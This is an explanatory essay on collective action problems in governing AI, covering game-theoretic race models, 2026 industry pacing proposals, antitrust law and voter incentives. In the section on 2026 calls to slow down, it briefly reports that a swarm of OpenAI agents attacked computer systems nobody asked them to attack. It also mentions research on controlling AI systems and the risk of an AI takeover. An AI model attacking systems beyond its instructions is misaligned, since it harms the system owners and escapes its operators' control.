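# Collective action problems in governing powerful technologies, and how government and industry could pay for oversight

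## What a collective action problem is

A collective action problem arises when every member of a group would gain if all of them acted, but each gains more by leaving the work to others. For example, fishing crews that share a shrinking stock would all earn more over the years if they all caught less, yet any single crew earns more by fishing as hard as it can. Countries face the same kind of problem over the air they share. The idea comes from economics and political science, and it helps explain why a society can recognise that a technology is dangerous and still fail to restrain it.

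Many of these problems concern public goods. A public good is a benefit that nobody can be excluded from and that one person's use does not diminish, such as national defence. Because people receive it whether or not they pay, each has a reason to free ride, or benefit without paying. Oversight of a technology means testing, inspecting and, where the law allows, restraining its developers on behalf of the public, and it is much like a public good. When inspectors keep a faulty reactor design off the grid, they protect households downwind and the reputation of every other reactor builder, including those who would never have paid for an inspector.

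### Five developers and one evaluator

Suppose that five frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, could set up a shared body to test their models for dangerous abilities. Each can give $10 million or nothing. Every dollar given produces $2 of benefit by preventing accidents and maintaining public confidence, and all five share that benefit equally, whether or not they gave. A developer therefore gets back 40 cents of each dollar it gives. The table shows one developer's net gain or loss, in millions of dollars.

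| Other developers that give | It gives $10 million | It gives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 10 | 16 |

In every row, the developer ends up $6 million better off by keeping its money. If all five reason this way, nobody gives and all end with nothing, although each could have had $10 million.

The trap arises because each dollar given returns only $0.40 to the giver but $2, five times as much, to the group. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, credits the general form to Robyn Dawes, who in 1980 defined a social dilemma by two conditions: each person does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect. With two players, this is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each suspect does better by confessing, though both would do better if both kept silent.

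A conditional promise changes what a developer gains by refusing to pay. If the five are offered a contract under which everyone pays or nobody does, a developer that refuses to sign gets nothing instead of $16 million. If all five sign, it gets $10 million. *Earth stewardship* describes the same change in incentives among countries that commit themselves on condition that most others do. The contract has to be binding, because once the other four have paid, a developer would again get $6 million more by keeping its money.

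### Olson's argument and its exceptions

The economist Mancur Olson made the general argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a group with a common interest will not necessarily pursue it. Social scientists had mostly assumed that groups pursue their interests as individuals do. Olson started from an ordinary competitive market, where all the firms want a higher price and would get one if they all produced less. But a small firm that cuts its own output loses sales without detectably raising the price. It has no better reason to pay dues to a lobby that campaigns for price supports, since it would benefit from the supports whether or not it paid. Olson wrote that this holds "even when there is unanimous agreement" about the goal and the means.

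Olson observed that no major state in modern history has managed to fund itself through voluntary contributions, even though states can call on patriotism, a common culture and everyone's need for law and order. They all collect taxes, which suggests that collective action problems affect people as well as firms, even though people may be more loyal.

Compulsion is thus one way for large groups to solve the problem. The other is a private reward that only contributors receive, which Olson's dictionary article *collective action* (2008) calls a selective incentive. American farm organisations gained much of their membership by deducting dues from the rebates paid by co-operatives and insurance companies tied to them. Associations of doctors and lawyers offer members journals, referrals and insurance. People join for benefits such as insurance, and their dues also fund lobbying.

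Small groups are harder to predict. Olson showed that one member will pay for a public good alone if that member's own benefit exceeds the full cost. In the evaluator example, the good costs $10 million and each of the five developers gets a benefit of $4 million, so nobody pays alone. If one developer instead received 60 per cent of the $20 million total benefit and the other four received 10 per cent each, the large one would gain $2 million after paying the full cost. Each of the small ones would also gain $2 million, without paying anything. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and he expected such groups to provide much less of the good than would serve them best.

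Five equal developers fall between these cases. None would pay alone, but if one stopped paying, the evaluator would lose a fifth of its budget, and the others would notice and perhaps stop too. Fear of that might keep each of them paying. Olson wrote of a member in this position, "He might; or he might not," and held that theory could not settle the question. His argument therefore gives much stronger grounds for expecting collective action to fail among the millions of citizens who would benefit from safer AI than among the handful of companies that build it.

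He also distinguished between two kinds of joint action, and the difference matters for what those companies might attempt together. Any number of firms can join a campaign for lower taxes without reducing the benefit to the others, so the organisers welcome newcomers and can succeed without a few firms. A pact to hold back output and raise the price needs almost every firm, because even one holdout can expand and take the sales. Paying for a shared evaluator resembles the tax campaign, while an agreement to slow development looks more like the price pact, since a developer that refuses can take its rivals' customers.

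### Groups that governed themselves

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how groups actually used common-pool resources, such as fisheries, pastures and irrigation canals. As with public goods, it is hard to keep people from using these resources, but what one user takes is no longer available to the others. According to standard theory, the users would ruin such a resource unless a government or a private owner took charge of it.

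Ostrom and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies and found enough detail to compare 47 irrigation systems and 44 groups of inshore fishers. Of the 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, 18 performed well, a larger share than among government-run systems. Thirty-three of the fishing groups had informal rules on who could fish where and how.

No particular rule separated the successes from the failures. The arrangements that lasted had broader conditions in common:

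- Everyone knew who could use the resource and where it ended.
- The rules suited local circumstances, and costs followed benefits.
- Most users had a say in changing the rules.
- Monitors were users themselves or answered to them.
- Penalties started low and rose for repeat offenders.
- Users could settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government recognised the users' right to make rules.
- Where the resource belonged to a larger system, local bodies worked within larger ones.

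A later review of more than 100 studies found that about two-thirds of them supported the list. Ostrom also found that people who did not know one another and could not talk behaved much as the pessimists' models of selfish players predicted. Talk alone may not be enough. *Learning from regulatory failure* describes an experiment in which groups managed a shared pool of resources. 96 per cent of the groups agreed on a conservation plan, but only about a third set up any means of enforcing it. The groups with enforcement cooperated better.

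AI developers meet some of Ostrom's conditions for cooperation, because there are few of them and their executives can talk to each other. But new companies can enter the industry, and a rival's training runs are much harder to monitor than a neighbour's fishing boat.

### Stag hunts and games of chicken

In the evaluator example, a developer gains by holding back no matter what the others do. Some failures look the same from outside but lack this feature.

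One collective action problem is the stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. For example, two companies might sell products so alike that an accident at either would ruin public trust in both. A market without accidents is worth 7 to each company, a market after an accident is worth 3, and thorough testing costs 3. An accident will happen unless both companies test thoroughly. The first number in each cell is company A's result.

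| | B tests | B skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A skips testing | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B tests, A does best to test as well, so neither company is tempted to cheat. But A does better by testing only if it believes the chance that B will test is above three in four, and the same is true for B, so doubt could lead either company to skip testing. Assuring each company that the other will test is enough to get both to test, without punishment. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this structure a trust dilemma and describes a race between states to build superintelligence as one.

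The game of Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers steer at each other and the one who swerves loses face. Suppose two companies depend on the same free software, which has a dangerous flaw. Fixing the flaw costs 2 in total and is worth 4 to each company. If both agree to pay, each pays 1.

| | B pays | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A waits | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each company would rather pay for the whole repair than leave the flaw open, but would prefer that the other pay. So each may wait for the other, and the flaw stays open. Assuring a company that its rival will pay doesn't help, because it gives the company more reason to wait. The two need a way to decide whose turn it is to pay.

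### Sums, weakest links and single efforts

The payoffs depend in part on how contributions combine. The economist Scott Barrett classified cross-border public goods on this basis in a chapter of *Cross-Cutting Issues* (International Task Force on Global Public Goods, 2006).

Some goods depend only on the total of everyone's contributions. Cuts in greenhouse gases are an example, because emissions from power stations do the same harm wherever they are released. A country will usually make its cheapest cuts unprompted and then stop, because it considers only its own benefit. Its cuts can also push polluting industry abroad, raising emissions there. The evaluator's arithmetic holds for this kind of good, which countries have struggled to provide through climate treaties.

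In other collective action problems, the outcome depends on the country that does the least. Antibiotics keep working only if doctors everywhere prescribe them carefully, because resistant bacteria that breed in one country spread to others. Eradicating smallpox likewise required every country to eliminate the disease. It took about $100 million in extra spending and saved the world roughly $1.35 billion a year. Barrett judged that coordination should have been enough, because the last country with the disease would itself gain by ending it. But some poor countries lacked the means and needed outside money, and the campaign nearly failed.

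A third kind needs only a single best effort. Researchers in the United States developed the polio vaccines for American patients, with money from a private foundation, and doctors then used them worldwide. *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, in Resources, gives the starker example of an asteroid heading for the Earth, where one country would find it worthwhile to pay for deflecting it alone. But a country has this incentive only if it would gain more than the whole cost. Tropical diseases that don't affect rich countries have drawn far less research.

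AI safety has parts of each kind. Each contribution to a shared evaluator adds to the total. The secrecy of a dangerous model may depend on the least secure company that holds a copy. A single laboratory could find a method of controlling AI systems that all the others then adopt, provided it publishes the method.

### How AI cases differ, and three remedies

De Neufville and Baum (2021), in *Collective action on artificial intelligence*, applied this theory to AI, which earlier work on AI had mostly not done. They define "collective action" broadly, as any actions of two or more agents that combine to achieve a result, so the term covers easy cases as well as hard ones. They mainly distinguish cases where private and common interests converge, such as agreeing on a common technical platform, from cases where they diverge, as in a hostile race. They also ask whether providers can exclude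 people from a good, whether use depletes it, and whether one actor's effort is enough to provide it. They focus mostly on races, both near-term military ones and longer-term ones to build machines with general or superhuman intelligence. They don't consider every race harmful, since some could bring useful systems sooner.

The paper compares government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by the community concerned. For the five developers, regulation could mean a compulsory charge. In a market solution, the evaluator would sell something it can withhold, such as a safety certificate that customers demand. Under self-organisation, the developers would agree their own contract, with monitoring of the sort Ostrom described. According to de Neufville's summary of the paper (2021), none of the three is enough for the whole range of AI problems, and a mixture may work better.

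*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a similar division into market, state and commons, and adds that even a free good needs rules about who maintains it. Copying a dataset takes nothing from anyone, but documenting it, hosting it and defending its licence take work.

### Three reasons for doing nothing

If none of the five companies pays the evaluator, an outsider could attribute this to free riding, lack of trust or real disagreement about the risk.

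A free rider believes that the evaluator is worth having and hopes the others will fund it. A distrustful developer is willing to pay its share, perhaps because the evaluator cannot work on a partial budget, but fears being the only one to pay. A developer that disagrees puts the benefit lower. If it thinks each dollar buys only 80 cents of benefit, it expects a fully funded evaluator to cost $50 million, provide $40 million in benefits, and leave each company $2 million worse off. On that view, the companies would not gain by funding the evaluator together, so there is no collective action problem.

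Which game people are in can therefore depend on how large they think the danger is. In the game modelled in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), mutual caution leaves players better off than mutual recklessness only once the maximum risk passes about 13 per cent. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) likewise tie the prospects of cooperation between two countries to the risks they perceive. They want any agreement to rest on common knowledge of those risks, meaning that each side knows the risks and knows that the other does. *Misjudgment Exacerbates Collective Action Problems* reports nine experiments in which a bias in judgment could lead even altruistic people to make a shared problem worse. The bias also affected elected policymakers.

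People can agree that a technology is dangerous, however, without anyone agreeing to pay for guardrails. Executives and co-founders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three of the leading AI developers, signed an open letter asking for guardrails on AI. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* objects that the letter never specifies who should pay for them.

Two tests would help show why a developer refuses to pay. If it sees proof that the other four have paid, a distrustful developer will pay, but a free rider still won't. If all five are offered a binding contract under which everyone pays or nobody does, both of those developers will sign, and only one that doubts the benefit will refuse. Without such tests, an outsider must rely mostly on what companies say, and a company that wants to free ride has a motive to claim that it doubts the risk, because doubt sounds better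 than unwillingness to pay.

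## Why developers keep racing when they know the danger

The leading AI developers can't easily claim to be unsure about the risk. In July 2026 their employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. It had 1,386 signatures by September (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*). The signatories include Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, several of his co-founders, and OpenAI head of safety Saachi Jain (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

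Outside experts worry about the race itself. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On average, the experts estimated a 16.6 per cent chance that competition between developers or states would lead to a catastrophe within five years if nobody added new safeguards. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With practical safeguards, the estimate fell to 10 per cent or less.

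Yet two months after the letter, the companies were still in "an outright race to win market share" (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Racing here means developing at full speed, and pacing means holding development to a rate that safety work can match. Formal models help explain why companies that understand the danger still race, and when they would stop.

### Cutting precautions to win

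*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early model of this kind, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take. The team with the highest score for skill minus precautions wins, and the fewer precautions it took, the likelier its AI is to cause a disaster. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and so does more hostility between them. More surprisingly, so does more information about the teams' skill. In one example, two teams each regard a rival's success as no better than a disaster, and skill ranges up to 1.5 times what a team can add to its score by dropping every precaution. The risk of disaster is 25 per cent if neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, 50 per cent if each knows only its own, and 52 per cent if both know both.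 A team that learns it is weak cuts precautions to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts them to stay ahead. Ignorance is always safest in this model, but full disclosure can be safer than private knowledge when hostility is low and skill matters little. With hostility halved and skill ranging up to only 0.25 times the gain from dropping every precaution, the risk is 83 per cent under full disclosure and 89 per cent if each team knows only its own skill.

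### Two firms and a safety threshold

Those teams choose their precautions once. Real developers watch each other's releases and change course, and Fudenberg and Koh model that.

In their model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster can strike at any time. The hazard, or rate at which disasters arrive, may grow with the distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

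Until then, each unit of a firm's own capability adds alpha to its profit, and each unit of its rival's capability subtracts beta. Alpha is larger than beta, so both firms earn more if they advance together. The danger depends only on the leader. A firm that slows down while its rival races on therefore loses profit and still faces the same disaster.

Suppose that alpha minus beta is 0.2, the safety threshold moves at half the firms' top speed (g = 0.5), and firms discount future profits at r = 0.25 a year. Suppose also that the hazard is the same at any point above the threshold, and that all the firms start at the threshold.

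If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of 0.2 a year, but the discount rate, r, and the hazard both reduce what future profits are worth today. Each firm's future profits are then worth 1/(r − 0.2 + hazard) times its current yearly profit. If both pace, they move at half speed, so profits grow at only 0.1 a year, but there is no hazard. Each firm's future profits are then worth 1/(r − 0.1) times its current yearly profit, or 6.7 years of it.

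| Hazard per year above the threshold | Value if both race | Value if both pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 0.10 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 6.7 |

The two strategies are worth the same at a hazard of 0.1. Below that, the firms jointly prefer racing, so they would race even if they merged or signed an unbreakable pact.

At a hazard of 0.05 a year, a race carries a 39 per cent chance of disaster within ten years. The firms accept that risk because they count only their own lost profit, not the harm to everyone else. In the example, racing earns the two firms together more than pacing does, by 6.7 times one firm's current yearly profit. Discounted at the same rate, the expected harm to outsiders is a sixth of the harm a disaster would do them. So if a disaster would do outsiders harm worth more than 40 times one firm's yearly profit, the expected harm from racing exceeds the firms'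 gain, leaving aside what customers gain from faster progress.

Coordination among the firms can't solve this, because they have no collective action problem with each other. Outsiders bear the loss, so somebody has to act for them by limiting the pace or making the firms pay for the harm. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms bore any of society's losses.

Faster safety research can also help. If the threshold moved at 0.8 of top speed instead of 0.5, the firms would give up less growth by pacing. Pacing would then be worth 11.1 to them, more than the 10 they get from racing at a hazard of 0.05.

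### When restraint can hold

Above a hazard of 0.1, both firms would earn more by pacing, but they may not do so. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, pairs of strategies that neither firm would gain by abandoning. Their main theorem gives two cutoffs.

The lower threshold is (1 − g)(alpha − beta). In the example it is 0.1, the hazard at which the firms are jointly indifferent between racing and pacing. When the hazard is below this threshold, permanent pacing is not an equilibrium, because either firm can race at full speed and secure at least the value of a joint race, whatever its rival does.

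The upper cutoff, (1 − g) times alpha, depends on alpha itself, so it can't be found from the table alone. If alpha is 0.5 and beta is 0.3, the cutoff is 0.25. When the hazard is above the cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not, because a firm with a lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

Both racing and pacing are equilibria when the hazard is between 0.1 and 0.25. At a hazard of 0.2, a firm facing a rival that always races gets 4 if it races too and 2 if it goes at half speed. So if each firm expects the other to race, both do, even though they would get 6.7 each by pacing together. This is much like the stag hunt, except that trust alone doesn't sustain pacing. A firm would get more by racing, 10 instead of 6.7, if its rival never responded. It is deterred because it expects the rival to respond by racing too, which would reduce its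 payoff to 4.

The threat works only if the rival notices in time. Developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a version in which a firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag. A firm that cheats can build a lead during the lag and keep it after the race begins. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.2, their formula implies that pacing holds for any lag up to 5.9 years. At a hazard of 0.12, just above the lower cutoff, the longest tolerable lag is about 11 months. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is, and above the upper cutoff, it holds for any lag.

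Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting outside inspectors work inside the company as "embedded evaluators". Armstrong and colleagues, however, found that information makes a race worse. The results differ because teams in Armstrong's model choose only once, so they can use what they learn only to decide how many precautions to drop. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond later, which lets them use the information to enforce a deal. AI developers release new models often and react to one another, so Fudenberg and Koh's model fits them better on this point.

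People in a laboratory behave somewhat like the modelled firms. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants based their choices on what their opponent had just done and on who was ahead, and they were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. In the model too, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. A leader that wants to pace has to wait for that firm to catch up, and may refuse to wait if safety work is too far behind.

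The model assumes only two firms, which agree on the hazard and can see the safety threshold. There are more AI developers than that, and they disagree about both the hazard and the threshold. Nobody knows the values of alpha, beta or the hazard for the AI industry, so the model can't show which of the three regions the companies are in.

### The pull of the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify a race among three developers. Each chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. A one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds of becoming the commercial leader, relative to a rival, by 2.5.

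Gan bases the stakes on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI goes from automating machine-learning engineers' work to surpassing human scientists in every field within 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe during that time. Under a common rule chosen to maximise the three companies' joint payoff, the same progress takes 69 months and the risk falls to 6 per cent.

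The industry as a whole would accept another month of delay if it reduced the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, but a racing company would require a reduction of 8.3 points. Of those 8.3 points, 0.25 come from impatience for profit, another 0.5 from each company counting only its own share of the harm its speed causes, and the remaining 7.5 from fear of losing the prize.

This breakdown is less informative than it looks, though, because Gan set the strength of the contest so that companies in the model would spend half their computing power on capability research. The 7.5 figure is the value needed to explain a race that fast, and nobody has measured it. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the reduction that a racing company demands drops to 1.7 points.

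The companies in Gan's model keep racing at a level of risk that would stop the firms in the earlier example. In that example, a 75 per cent chance of disaster in 18 months would put the hazard far above the upper cutoff. One reason for the difference is that each company in Gan's model fixes its research share at the start and can't reward or punish its rivals later.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

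In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) argued that AI companies should slow down because AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of research on control could greatly reduce the risk.

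Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company admits embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei stressed that pacing doesn't mean halting progress or the training of new models.

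Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably, and Fudenberg and Koh add Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called it a rare moment of agreement among the major developers, but saw other forces still pushing for speed. Karpf was warier, pointing out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that freezes everyone's position benefits the leader more than its rivals, which is a reason not to let the leader write it, even though it doesn't make the rule a bad one.

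*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes five elements for a US law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in research on the next one.

Anthropic also took some steps alone. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. Anthropic also adopted its own 14-day waiting period.

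Forecasters soon estimated how much such measures would slow AI development. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the project's model to test the waiting periods. The effects were small because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed a stricter rule: companies would disclose how they use their computing power, auditors would check the figures, and no company could use more than a set share for capability research.

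| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic postpones pretraining by at least six weeks | 2 to 3 days (Lifland) | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before a new model helps build the next | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence |
| 15 per cent cap on computing power for capability research, from January 2027 | About a year (Larsen and Dean) | A runaway acceleration of AI progress |

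These estimates aren't independent, since they come from the AI Futures Project or use its model, and they measure delays to different events. Still, only the cap's estimated delay comes close to the year or two that Amodei wanted. Larsen and Dean think even a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. Lifland expects that making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, which American companies couldn't manage without a deal with China.

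Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. Amodei called the 14-day wait a first small step and an experiment. A company that acts alone has good reason to keep such steps small, since rivals can catch up while it waits.

Common limits would remove that reason. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One limit would be on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text and falls as models improve. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, thought this limit was worth having but weaker than other options. Developers could game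 the measure. Pachocki acknowledged that it also misses improvements made after pretraining and is hard to compare between companies.

### Antitrust law

Any private agreement on pace may also be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bars competitors from agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise among rivals to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like the pact to hold back output that Olson described. Amodei acknowledged in his first essay that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

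He asked for a narrow waiver to cover certain conversations about safety, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a law. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking an injunction and triple damages. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

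The complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, not leaked documents, and it doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other companies' replies as acceptance, and they cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk they were taking. Firms in a stag hunt would use public assurances to escape the bad outcome, but here the plaintiffs are using such assurances as evidence against the companies.

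Lawyers disagree about how much the law forbids. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether safety cooperation needs an exemption from antitrust law. Most opposed one but would welcome guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects to challenge a plan. One expert cited a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

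Another pointed to the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The society had banned competitive bidding among its members and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected that defence in 1978. If courts apply the same reasoning to AI, companies couldn't justify a slowdown by showing that it prevents disasters, because preventing disasters isn't a benefit to competition.

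In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and argue that safety talks can proceed without one. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he points to several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection. Gan notes that the Justice Department already weighs the benefits of qualifying research ventures and standards bodies against their harms, instead of condemning them outright.

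So the law leaves the most room for shared tests and standards, and the least for limits on speed. But tests and standards don't remove the reason to race. On 29 September six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. It carries no penalties and sets no limit on pace. In Gan's model, if all three companies raised the share of computing power they use for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, they would also raise the share they use for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, or to 4 per cent if a common rule also limited their speed.

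A law that set the pace for every developer would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey it have not made an agreement with each other. One expert on the Chamber's panel preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had already shown that their incentives don't keep the public safe.

### Whether a good example spreads

Until such a law exists, Amodei puts much of his hope in a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company adopts a responsible practice and competition for staff, customers and good press pushes the others to follow. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had won them over. After a few recruits do this, he writes, those companies "become much more interested". Rivals can also adopt safety methods that a company publishes.

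Embedded evaluators may be an example. In September, Anthropic promised to admit them, and Amodei says the White House Accord advocated similar steps for the industry later that month. The timing fits his account but doesn't show that the promise caused the change. The evidence about recruits comes only from Amodei.

Amodei also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic races towards superintelligence in order to lead by example, which induces others to race too. If even the best company's precautions are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the example isn't worth the acceleration, and a company could set much the same example from second place.

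Both could be right about different practices. Admitting an inspector or publishing a safety method barely slows a company and gives it something to show recruits. Slowing down gives rivals part of the prize and may not attract recruits who want to work on the strongest models. In Gan's model, if one of the three developers cuts its capability research to the level the common rule would set, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is only 27 per cent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

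Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful, provided that a leader has reason to believe its rivals will stop racing once they catch up. In one of their examples, a firm with a small lead slows down and lets its rival catch up. If the rival then slows down too, both stay at the safety threshold for good. If the rival races on, the leader's payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had never slowed down. The loss is small, but a profit-maximising leader will not slow down if it expects that loss. The endorsements from Altman, Musk and Hassabis give a leader little reason to expect rivals to stop, because a company that meant to keep racing could have made the same endorsements.

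## Why governments do not act on risks that voters acknowledge

In the autumn of 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies asked the US government to regulate them. A law could set one pace for every developer without exposing them to an antitrust suit. Voters seemed to agree with the request, as Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 per cent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. Yet in early December the main bills were still pending in Congress.

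The way democracies work may partly explain this inaction. Voters may not reward prevention, the companies that bear the cost of a rule are better organised than the public that benefits, lawmakers can't easily foresee a new technology's harms, and a few people can stop a bill.

### What voters reward

From 1985 to 2004, the US federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief after natural disasters and $195 million a year on preparing for them. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) examines election results for an explanation of this difference.

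Researchers studied nearly all of the 3,141 US counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared federal disaster spending in the three years before each election with the vote for the president's party. Their model allowed for lasting differences between counties, national swings, disaster damage and each county's previous vote. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.77 percentage points in a county, and each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote.

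Yet preparedness saved far more than it cost. Raising it by 1 per cent over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 per cent, or $49.4 million. Each dollar spent therefore saved $7.37 within one four-year cycle. Including later cycles, the saving was about $15, after allowing for 4 per cent annual interest and 6 per cent annual depreciation.

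The estimate is rough. Its standard error implies a 95 per cent range of about $1.60 to $13 for the first cycle's saving. It is also an average, so an extra dollar would save less if agencies already fund the most urgent projects.

The paper's tests suggest that voters reward private benefits and ignore public goods, although its title attributes the problem to short-sightedness. Projects won no votes even when they began and ended within one presidential term. Relief won votes when it was paid directly to individuals, but not when it was spent on shared needs such as clearing debris.

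Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters do care about preventing disasters. In their national surveys, large majorities wanted to spend more on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or cuts to other programmes. Respondents also rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief. In real elections, ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other measures.

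Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters seldom hear about preparedness spending, while relief follows a disaster already in the news. Politicians may also misread the public. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think voters care more about relief than preparedness.

Both findings can be true, because Healy and Malhotra measured votes after real spending, while the surveys described prevention to people and asked what they wanted. A politician who expects no credit for prevention has little reason to spend on it, whatever the reason voters withhold it. But if voters withhold credit because they don't notice prevention, publicity could help.

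AI testing has the same problem, because nobody sees the accident that a test prevented. Voters do see their electricity bills, and in late September 2026 the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the November midterm elections was a "relatively toothless" one on consumer electricity costs, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026).

### Who pays and who benefits

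Olson's argument about large and small groups applies to lobbying. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI developers $200 million each and would be worth $10 to each of 260 million adults. The total benefit of $2.6 billion is more than twice the total cost of $1 billion. But each developer would gain by spending up to $200 million to stop the rule, while few adults would give up an afternoon to defend $10.

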